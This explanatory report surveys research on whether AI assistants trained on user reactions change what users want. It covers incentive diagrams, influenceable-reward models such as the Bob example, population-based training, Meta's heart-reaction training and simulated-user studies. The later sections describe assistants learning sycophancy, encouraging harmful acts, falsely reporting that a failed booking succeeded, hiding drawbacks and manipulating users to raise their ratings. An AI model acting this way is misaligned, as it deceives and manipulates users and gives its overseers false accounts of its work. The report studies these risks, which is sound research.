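# Measuring whether conversational assistants change what their users want

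## What it means for an assistant to change what users want

Conversational assistants are AI systems built on large language models. They answer questions, draft texts, give advice or keep people company. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose assistants, while Replika is designed for companionship. Developers train and choose these systems partly based on how users react to them. An assistant can get better reactions by serving people better, but it could also get them by changing its users so that they come to want what it gives.

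In an invented case, a group of people start using an assistant in January. In month 1 they give a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down to 60% of the replies they rate, and in month 6 those who are still active do so for 70%. The company may attribute the increase to a better product, and a critic may attribute it to the assistant making users easier to please. The two percentages are not enough to tell what caused the increase.

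### Rival explanations for the rise

At least seven things could lie behind it, and several can be true together:

1. The company improved the model.
2. Users learned to make better requests, or began to bring different ones.
3. Dissatisfied users left.
4. Different people now bother to rate, or the same people rate different replies.
5. Users changed their beliefs about the assistant, for instance about how competent it is.
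6. Users changed their rating standards, so that a middling reply now earns a thumbs-up.
7. Users changed their preferences, and now want the kind of reply that the assistant tends to give.

Models change within six months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in the year after GPT-4o's launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace, the January group would use two or three versions by the summer.

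Requests change too. Anthropic's Economic Index report on learning curves (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 once Anthropic also controlled for model, use case and country. Learning could explain the gap, but so could the traits of early adopters or the departure of some users, since Anthropic did not observe people who had signed up and later stopped. The mix of requests also changes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use, though *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that individual users' range of requests narrowed on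 one service and often widened on another.

People who keep using an assistant differ from those who quit. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), more intensive early use of a chatbot predicted continued use at follow-up, and the odds of continuing roughly doubled with each step up in intensity (odds ratio 1.95). In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found a weak correlation between length of ChatGPT use and satisfaction (0.18, among 139 users), and they suspect that dissatisfied users had already quit.

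Users rarely give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a programming assistant, counted thumbs on about 0.6% of turns, and *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found them on fewer than 2% of reports, all from users who chose to give them. Suppose the January group has 1,000 members who each receive 100 replies a month. At 0.6%, they would give 600 ratings, and the rise from 60% to 70% would be 60 more thumbs-up. A few dozen members who had started clicking thumbs-up could account for that rise.

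People's beliefs about an assistant change as they use it, even when nobody is trying to change them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment over repeated sessions, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. The standards people use to rate an assistant are harder to detect, but they seem to differ a great deal between people. Awan and his co-authors found that respondents whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another tool rated it 2.82. The two groups may have learned to expect different things, but people weren't assigned their first tool, so the groups may also have had different needs.

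### Why training makes the question pressing

Changed preferences differ from the other items on that list because developers train assistants on human judgments. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text, trains it on examples of good replies, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some signals can come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict how a reply will be judged. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval among the things it tries to reward.

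In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further signal. Before launch it tested the new version on a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns seemed favourable. The released model was sycophantic, affirming users' doubts, anger and impulses whether or not this was warranted. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. The company thinks the thumbs data was one of several contributing factors. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

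The episode is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether any user came to want different things. Whether training gives an assistant an incentive to change its users is a separate question from whether users do change. A person could answer yes to both and still think the change harmless or even welcome.

### Preferences, beliefs, skills, habits and standards

A woman starts stopping at the same café every morning. Her behaviour has changed, but the change could sit in several places:

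- A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes or options. With a cup of each already poured in front of her, she would rather drink the coffee than the tea.
- A *belief* is something she takes to be true, such as that the café opens at seven.
- A *skill* is something she can do. She has worked out how to order so that she gets the drink she likes.
- A *habit* is behaviour that a familiar situation sets off without fresh thought. She turns in at the door even on days when she isn't thirsty.
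- A *rating standard* is the level of quality she has in mind when she gives a particular score. After a year of station coffee, she gives four stars to anything hot.

Someone who goes to a café more often after hearing that it has bought better beans has changed her belief about the coffee but not her taste. Similarly, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that AI systems designed with behavioural science clearly change what people do, but that it is much less clear that they change what people prefer.

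Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) presents a formal model in which a person has separate preference and belief states at each moment. Both can change in response to what the AI does and how it presents things, and an investigator can only infer them from choices, feedback and language. The model also divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. These layers can change separately. Someone may come to want gentler comments on her drafts tonight while her wish to become a good writer remains unchanged, so researchers who claim that preferences have changed need to specify which layer they mean.

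Preferences also change without an assistant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways this happens. It distinguishes people who learn what they wanted all along from people whose values change, because only in the first case are the new preferences better informed than the old. This report uses *preference drift* to mean any gradual change in a person's preferences, whatever the cause, so the part that the assistant causes needs a separate definition.

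### Two futures of the same person

A *preference shift* is the difference between a person's preferences in two futures: one in which she uses the assistant, and one in which she spends the same months under a stated comparison. For a preference measured as a number, at month 6:

shift = preference with the assistant − preference under the comparison

A hypothetical user sees ten pairs of comments on her own writing. Each pair has one frank comment and one encouraging comment, and the two are equally accurate. In January she picks the encouraging comment in 4 pairs. In July, after six months with the assistant, she picks it in 8, so her preferences have drifted by 4 pairs. The shift, meaning the change the assistant caused, depends on how many encouraging comments she would have picked in July without the assistant.

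| Comparison over the same six months | Encouraging comments picked in July | Preference shift | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | +3 | Having this assistant at all |
| A search engine | 6 | +2 | Using it in place of an older tool |
| A neutral assistant, equally able but not trained on user reactions | 7 | +1 | This assistant's particular way of replying |

All three answers are correct, and how much the assistant shifted her preferences depends on the comparison. None of the three is the natural default. A search engine is a realistic alternative for many people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users and found that 60% preferred AI tools for finding information and 40% preferred a traditional search engine. For an assistant that teaches, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the standard.

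The comparison also needs a starting date. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a paper on programs that select posts and videos, examines how a user's preferences would have shifted under a different system "from the very beginning". If someone starts using an assistant in January but the comparison starts in June, any effect the assistant had before June is present in both futures, so the comparison misses it.

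Investigators can't observe the same person both with and without the assistant over the same period, so they have to estimate the shift from groups of people. But an average can hide individual changes. If half the users come to want more encouragement and the other half come to want less by the same amount, the average shift is zero although everyone has changed.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that show how much the comparison matters. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose an AI in future, against 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.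 Compared with a human chat, the AI chat raised the share who would choose an AI by almost 25 percentage points.

But 358 of the 529 people in the AI group, or 67.7%, had chosen the AI before the chat began. Measured against their own starting point they moved by only 2 or 3 points. Most of the gap opened on the other side, where the share choosing AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5% after people had talked with a stranger. (The later question asked about a future experience, so the before-and-after figures are not a perfect match.)

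The same paper reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Participants were randomly assigned a type of conversation, and the share changed by +11.6 points for personal conversations, +9.5 for open-ended ones, in which people talked about whatever they liked, and −1.2 for non-personal ones. Personal conversation therefore raised the share by 12.8 points compared with non-personal conversation and by 2.1 compared with open-ended conversation. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it can't measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

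Those points may not all be changes of preference in the strict sense, either. In the five-minute experiments, Shi and colleagues asked about beliefs separately from choices, and people who had talked with the AI rated it as much more supportive than they had expected. Someone who discovers that she can get support from the AI has changed her mind about the AI, even if she wants support exactly as much as before.

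### What "easier to please" means

A person is *easier to please* if she rates the same replies higher than she would have without the exposure. The test needs a fixed set of replies and, again, two futures. Suppose that in July, after six months with the assistant, she gives the set an average of 4.0 out of 5, and that in the comparison future she would have given it 3.5 on the same day. She is easier to please by half a point, regardless of how she rated the set in January.

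If one user rates the same set of replies higher than before, the increase can't come from better models, better requests or other users leaving. It could still come from changed beliefs, lower standards or changed preferences, so higher ratings alone don't prove that the user wants something different. Preferences can also change without affecting the average rating. A user might come to like long replies and dislike short ones, but her average over a set with equal numbers of each may stay the same.

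### Why months matter

A shift in what a user wants may disappear within a week of a session, accumulate over repeated conversations, or reverse, as when a user who liked praise in January is irritated by it in March. Suppose each day's conversation moves a person by 1 point on some scale, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated shift survives to the next day. The total levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) points, which is 2 if half survives and 20 if 95% does, although a single session would show the same 1-point shift in both cases.

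Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call effects longitudinal if they grow, or only appear, as the interaction goes on. They note that controlled trials typically last weeks. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) uses year-long follow-ups to argue that later consequences may differ from the benefits and worries people report when they first adopt a system.

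Longer studies are hard to interpret because people's goals change over months anyway, and so do the models. Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 participants, who had been active for 714 days on average. The share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the change was most pronounced after the release of GPT-4o. A one-session experiment could not have detected this rise. But if the newer model made more suggestions, people would have followed more of them even if they themselves had not changed.

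## When training rewards an assistant for changing its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the basic argument about programs that choose posts and videos on social media. Such a program gets a reward whenever a user clicks. It can get more reward by finding out what she likes and showing her that, or by showing her things that change her so that her clicks become easier to predict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2019 talk in which Russell described reinforcement learning as changing the state of the world to get more reward, and added that "the state of the world in this case is your brain".

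Training can reward a program for changing its users even if the program doesn't understand people or intend to manipulate them. Suppose users who see angry posts in the morning click more in the afternoon, and the afternoon clicks count towards the reward for the morning's choice. Training will then make angry morning posts more common. In this literature, a system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would raise the system's score, whether or not the system has motives.

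*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which this happened. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. It learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, and its later ones then succeeded more consistently by catering to the polarised views. The simulation made polarisation possible, so it is evidence about what such an algorithm does when it can polarise people, but not about how easily real people polarise.

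### Two conditions for an incentive

Carey and Langlois's co-authors included Tom Everitt, then at the AI company DeepMind, and the group turned Russell's argument into a test that anyone can run on a diagram. Draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, and mark the system's decision (which post to show) and its score (clicks). The system can have an incentive to control the user's opinions only if two conditions hold:

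1. The content changes the user's opinions.
2. The changed opinions change the system's score.

In the diagram, this means a path of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the score. Carey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but putting a lecture online doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

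A path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on quantities such as click rates. If polarised users click as often as everyone else, the system gains nothing by polarising them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) states the requirement as having both the ability and a motive to influence users.

For assistants, only measurements on people can show whether the first condition holds. The second depends on how the developer scores the assistant, which someone with access to the training set-up could check without studying any users. For example, if a developer scores a coding assistant only on whether its programs pass automatic tests, changing a user's tastes can't raise the score.

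### Scoring against the user's original opinions

Almost any content might influence someone, so Carey and colleagues propose removing the second condition rather than the first. The developer rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, instead of for actual clicks. If the system turns a user interested in gardening into an angry reader of political news, her actual clicks may rise sharply, but the reward still depends on what a gardener would have clicked. *Agent Incentives* (2021) repeats the proposal and notes that the system would still deliver content people want, because that raises the predicted clicks.

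The weakness is in how the developer obtains the predictions. Carey and colleagues warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of changing opinions, and suggested learning them from users who had each seen only one post. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed why this matters. Developers commonly fit a click predictor to past users' behaviour, and the content those users saw had already changed them. If past gardeners who saw an angry post early on went on to click more, the predictor may learn that angry posts work well on gardeners. The system then earns reward for showing a new gardener an angry post, although its score isn't calculated from that user's changed opinions.

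Kenton and colleagues offer a way to detect this. They ask whether the system, after retraining, would choose different posts if people responded to the content differently, for instance if angry posts calmed them down. If so, its influence on opinions is a means of raising its score. A system scored by a predictor fitted to past clicks would choose different posts, because those clicks would have been different. A system scored by a predictor that excludes opinion change would choose the same posts. The same diagram can describe both systems, so the diagram alone can't show that either is safe.

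An assistant's reward model can have the same flaw. If the developer trains it on ratings from people who have used the assistant for months, those ratings reflect any changes the assistant has made to their tastes.

### A model of a user who can change

Diagrams show where an incentive to influence someone could arise, but not when doing so is worthwhile. To address that, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model called a Markov decision process. In the standard version, a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and each action affects which state comes next. A single fixed rule determines the rewards.

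A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, lets the person who judges the system change along the way. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as the conversation so far.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how she evaluates what the system does.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
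- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

In this notation, the two conditions are that T makes θ′ depend on the action, so content changes the user, and that R gives different rewards for different θ, so the change can affect the score.

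A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate them. For example, someone who turns down a second breakfast because she has just eaten the first may look as if her reward function has changed. An incentive to change θ could therefore affect what a user wants, believes or feels, or how generously she rates.

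Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of doing nothing, where a policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each situation. There is an incentive for influence if every policy with the best possible score makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. For preferences, this difference is the preference shift measured against having no AI. The definition also counts side effects, which the diagram test does not. For example, a system scored purely on acting at random might change people by accident.

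When people can change, the developer has to choose whose judgement counts, a problem that a fixed reward rule hides. Over H steps, called the *horizon*, two of the options are:

real-time score = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

initial score = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Both sums run from t = 0 to t = H − 1. The real-time score rates each step by what the person wants at that step, while the initial score rates every step by what she wanted at the start.

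### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. The rewards are:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
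| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the material, even in a future where he has come to believe it, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, so no policy is best under both sets of preferences.

Bob starts in his natural state. The total scores depend on the horizon and on which Bob does the judging:

| Steps | Always show, real-time score | Always show, initial score | Never show, either score |
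|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +30 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +100 |

With real-time scoring, converting Bob is worse than doing nothing over one or two steps and the best policy from three steps onwards. The first step scores 110 points less than doing nothing, since Bob gives −100 where he would have given +10. Every later step scores 90 more. The total includes the natural Bob's objection, but only once, so the converted Bob's scores always outweigh it over a long enough horizon.

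Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states, deterministic changes and no way back from the influenced state. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after influencing the person than any policy earns without influencing her, real-time scoring creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. This holds however much she dislikes being influenced at the time, because the higher reward afterwards eventually makes up for any finite loss.

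One of their lesser-known examples is closer to how users rate an assistant. The person initially gives 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influence. Once influenced, she gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. She still prefers doing nothing by 5 points and has only become easier to please. Over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50, while influencing her on every step except the last scores 185. So the system can have an incentive to influence her even if this doesn't change her preference, and an investigator who looked only at her choices would miss what the system had gained.

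Carroll and colleagues argue that real-time scoring assumes that points from natural Bob and influenced Bob measure the same thing and can be added up. A defender of the method needs this assumption to argue that perhaps the system should convert Bob if he really is happier by 700 points over ten steps. Letting natural Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows would not help, because influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and so on without end.

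The mathematics also doesn't determine whether the influence is bad. The same numbers fit another example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad it did once she gets going. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would be less sure about Diana's case.

### Locking in the starting preferences

One option is to let the initial self judge everything, since natural Bob's judgement would have protected him. A developer might do this by learning a reward model once and then training the assistant against it. This works well in the table above, where showing conspiracy theories scores worse as the horizon grows.

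But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores +100 at every step. If he drifted back to his natural state and asked the system to stop, it would get the best score by ignoring him and converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in the influenced state, he will say he likes being in it.

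Their more realistic case is a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Getting better might involve changing how he evaluates the conversations, but the chatbot gets no credit for that change under the initial score.

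Scoring by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that he stays as he was. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. He would initially have scored a poet's life highly, so the assistant does best by pushing him into it and keeping him there, even though he now rates each step at −10. Initial scoring removes the reward for making him want something easier, but satisfying his original wish changes him anyway.

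The paper compares eight candidate objectives, including real-time and initial scoring. Each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings.

### How far ahead the score looks

Carroll and colleagues find that keeping the horizon short is a partial remedy. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but the horizon matters in three ways, and not all of them favor a short one.

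A longer training horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, training episodes of five conversations will never include the change. A longer horizon also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone, as with Bob. But it can also expose harms that a shorter horizon misses. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system scored on a single click does best with clickbait, while one scored over a longer period may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The same change might let a system find ways of making people addicted that it couldn't find when optimising one click at a time.

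As a result, an incentive to influence users can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if the novelty were wearing off. Influence is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

A developer who wants an assistant with a short horizon may not get one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learning system if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the system does it. Training for immediate reward is meant to keep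 the incentive to change users hidden, and the paper's experiments test how easily it is revealed.

Researchers built a small game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next step. A learner that counts only the current step's reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many copies of the learner trained side by side and the worst-performing 20% were regularly replaced with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each still learned from immediate reward alone. Copies that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop selected them.

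The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step, with no time to look ahead. A copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation when the copies are compared. Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning system set to ignore the future kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because it attributed the results of its previous action to its current one.

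In the same paper, a simulated news service was scored on how well it predicted which articles people would click. Showing a topic made users more interested in it, and users whose interests didn't match the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Part of this effect came from better predictions. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only once accuracy passed 60%. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the finding is that selection can amplify it.

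The user population also changed, and usually ended up with only one type of user. A system that scores better with predictable users can raise its score by making users more predictable or by driving the unpredictable ones away, but only the first changes any individual user. Departures are therefore more than a nuisance for the investigator, since an incentive to please users could itself cause them.

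Another attempt to hide the incentive rotated learners between environments, so that a learner that put effort into changing one environment would leave the benefit to another learner. This brought the behaviour in the small tests down to near its original level, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

### From single replies to whole releases

How much of this applies to an assistant depends on what its developer scores. A hypothetical writer gives frank comments on her draft 4 stars and encouraging ones 3. A single encouraging comment changes what she wants, and from then on she gives encouraging comments 5 stars and frank ones 2.

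If the developer rewards the assistant for each reply separately, the frank comment earns more, 4 stars to 3, because the later 5-star ratings count only towards later replies. If the developer instead rewards the total over a ten-reply conversation, always being frank earns 40 stars and always being encouraging earns 48. The two strategies tie at two replies, and encouragement is ahead from three onwards.

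Standard training on single replies gives an assistant little reason to change people for the sake of later reward. But a reply can still influence how the reader judges it, by flattering her or hiding a problem from her. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy as this kind of influence. When paid raters judge the replies, the direct incentive is to influence the raters, who may never use the assistant themselves.

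An assistant may also change its user without first getting a lower score. Suppose the writer had given the encouraging comment 4.5 stars from the beginning. Training on single replies would then favour encouragement straight away, and encouragement might also happen to change her tastes. She would then change even though, by the diagram test, there is no incentive to change her, because the reply would score the same if her tastes stayed as they were.

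Pooled ratings can then make the change spread. With the original numbers, if a share *p* of the assistant's users have changed as the writer did, for whatever reason, encouraging comments average 3 + 2*p* stars and frank ones 4 − 2*p*. Once more than a quarter of users have changed, a reward model fitted to everyone's ratings, with no information about who has changed, scores encouraging comments higher for all of them. The next version of the assistant then gives encouraging comments even to users who haven't changed, although training scores only one reply at a time.

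Scoring whole conversations lengthens the horizon, and the timing of the rating also matters. If the user gives one rating at the end, they judge the whole conversation by the preferences it has left them with. Bob's system would then convert him even in a one-step conversation, because influenced Bob gives +100 in retrospect, while natural Bob gives +10 for being left alone. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that training on live ratings over several turns was not known to be common practice. They also discuss training in simulated conversations against a fixed reward model, which resembles initial scoring and has the same risk of lock-in.

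Developers can also test several versions on users and release the one with the best retention, meaning the share of users who come back. This adds another round of optimization on top of training. A version that gets people into the habit of returning has an advantage in such a test even if its training rewarded only the next reply. OpenAI looked at usage patterns as well as ratings before releasing its sycophantic update in April 2025.

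There are reasons to expect this selection to be weaker than in the simulations. Krueger and colleagues found that large populations and frequent selection made hidden incentives more likely to affect behavior, and a company that compares a handful of versions a few times a year has neither. A two-week trial also can't reward a version for a change in users that takes three months to affect the results. If the company assigns users to versions at random, a version gains no advantage from what an earlier version did to users, because the versions it is compared with have the same kind of users.

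A developer can remove those limits by training on a forecast. Suppose a model predicts from each reply whether the user will still be active in three months, and the assistant picks the reply with the highest prediction. The assistant plans only one reply ahead, but it is optimising for an outcome three months away. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developer keeps deploying such a system, collecting new data and refitting the forecast, the process approaches full reinforcement learning on the long-term measure. They add that accurate forecasts are hard to get and that real users and services keep changing, so real systems may fall well short of the theoretical result. Still, the period the metric covers is a better guide to the horizon than the number of replies the assistant plans ahead.

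### What to measure

The theory also suggests which changes investigators should look for. Training for thumbs-up should favour changes that make people rate the same replies more highly. Training for retention should favour changes that bring people back. These changes can differ, since someone may return every day to an assistant she rates no better than before. If two assistants start from the same model and differ only in whether later user reactions count towards the score, the one whose score includes them should change users more, provided that changing them raises the score within the training horizon. Longer horizons do not always mean more influence, as the clickbait case shows.

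Carroll and colleagues assume that T and R are known, but for real users an investigator has to estimate how far a given kind of reply moves people, how long the change lasts and how it affects their later reactions. (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* attempts to do this from logs.) These quantities determine whether an incentive is worth worrying about. If changing someone takes 50 replies that each lose one star, and afterwards gains a tenth of a star per reply, the assistant needs another 500 replies to make up the loss. Training that scores ten-reply conversations would never reward this influence. If the influencing replies are also the ones people like best from the start, there is no loss to make up, and a horizon of one reply is enough to reward them.

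Popular replies can change people as a side effect, so a change in users does not by itself show that training rewarded it. An investigator could test whether it did by adapting the question that Kenton and colleagues ask about recommenders and training a second assistant on simulated users who respond to the same replies but whose tastes never change. If the second assistant behaves like the first, training was not rewarding the changes in users.

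## Whether models trained on user reactions learn to exploit them

Researchers have trained models on reactions from real and simulated users. A model *exploits* a reaction if it learns to get more of it without giving better replies, for instance by hiding mistakes that users would have marked down.

An assistant can exploit a user's tastes without changing them. If a writer has always liked encouragement, an assistant that learns to encourage her can get higher ratings from her even though her preferences haven't changed.

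### Training for hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply and tap a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the chatbot to get more hearts:

1. They chose the reaction. People give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, but at Meta's scale that is plenty. Hearts are also clearly positive, and people who give more of them are more likely to come back.
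2. They trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and whether the user had tapped the heart. They raised the share of hearts in this data to 10%. The model learned to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.
3. They trained the assistant, starting from a version of Meta's Llama 3. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.
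4. They made three versions, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.
5. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from real users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
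| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts, not from users. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million replies, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The analysis treated every prompt as independent, although one person could send many, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. This matters much more for the moderate version's 9.7% increase, which was only just significant (p = 0.034), than for the aggressive version's 28%.

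Training for hearts made the replies more cheerful but did not make them longer. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The assistant also learned to say goodbye. People often tap a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the more aggressively trained one sometimes responded to gibberish with repeated farewells.

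The farewells are an obvious case of exploitation, but they probably explain little of the gain. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million. If each of those had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Other ways of closing a conversation may have added more, and the warmer tone could account for much of the rest. It is harder to say whether the warmth is exploitation, since some people may have found it pleasant. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a warm reply could score well even if it was false.

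Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, defined as being active in days 8 to 14 after a person's first day. When the share of first-day replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, but people who liked the chatbot from the start may have both tapped more hearts and come back more.

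Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that people give to 0.1% of replies. The aggressive version raised the share of replies that got a heart by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that rise would increase their odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The live test therefore gives little reason to think that training for hearts brought more people back.

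Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model than heart reactions, because it lies further in the future and may have little to do with any particular reply. This is a practical obstacle for a developer who wants to train on forecasts of whether users will still be active in three months. Han and colleagues still list retention and trust among the signals to explore next.

The reward model also provides a rough check on whether users' tastes changed during the test. It was trained on hearts that people gave earlier, so its scores estimate how those earlier users would have reacted to the new replies. Its average score was 18% higher for the moderate version than for the baseline, and 33% higher for the aggressive one. Both increases are larger than the rise in real hearts, so existing tastes could account for the whole rise. However, training against a reward model tends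 to inflate its scores, so this check could miss a small change in users' tastes.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Meta balanced heart reactions against helpfulness and safety. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier, harsher set-up that rewarded an assistant for user approval alone. Language models played the users, because repeatedly deploying the assistant to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The assistant was a small Llama 3 model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test conversations. In each round, it talked with simulated users for one or two exchanges and was then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

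| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that always failed | Apparent success, since the user couldn't see the error | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to question the trip |
| Advice to someone undecided about a harmful act | A good short-term experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user went ahead |
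| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In the therapy and political settings, the assistant exploited desires and opinions that users already had. In the booking setting, it gave them a false belief. Only the advice setting resembles the incentive to change users, because there the assistant had to influence what someone did before getting a better rating. The researchers set up the simulated users to enjoy the harmful act, a setup they call unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn this kind of influence when it leads to better ratings, but doesn't measure how often it would lead to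 better ratings from real people.

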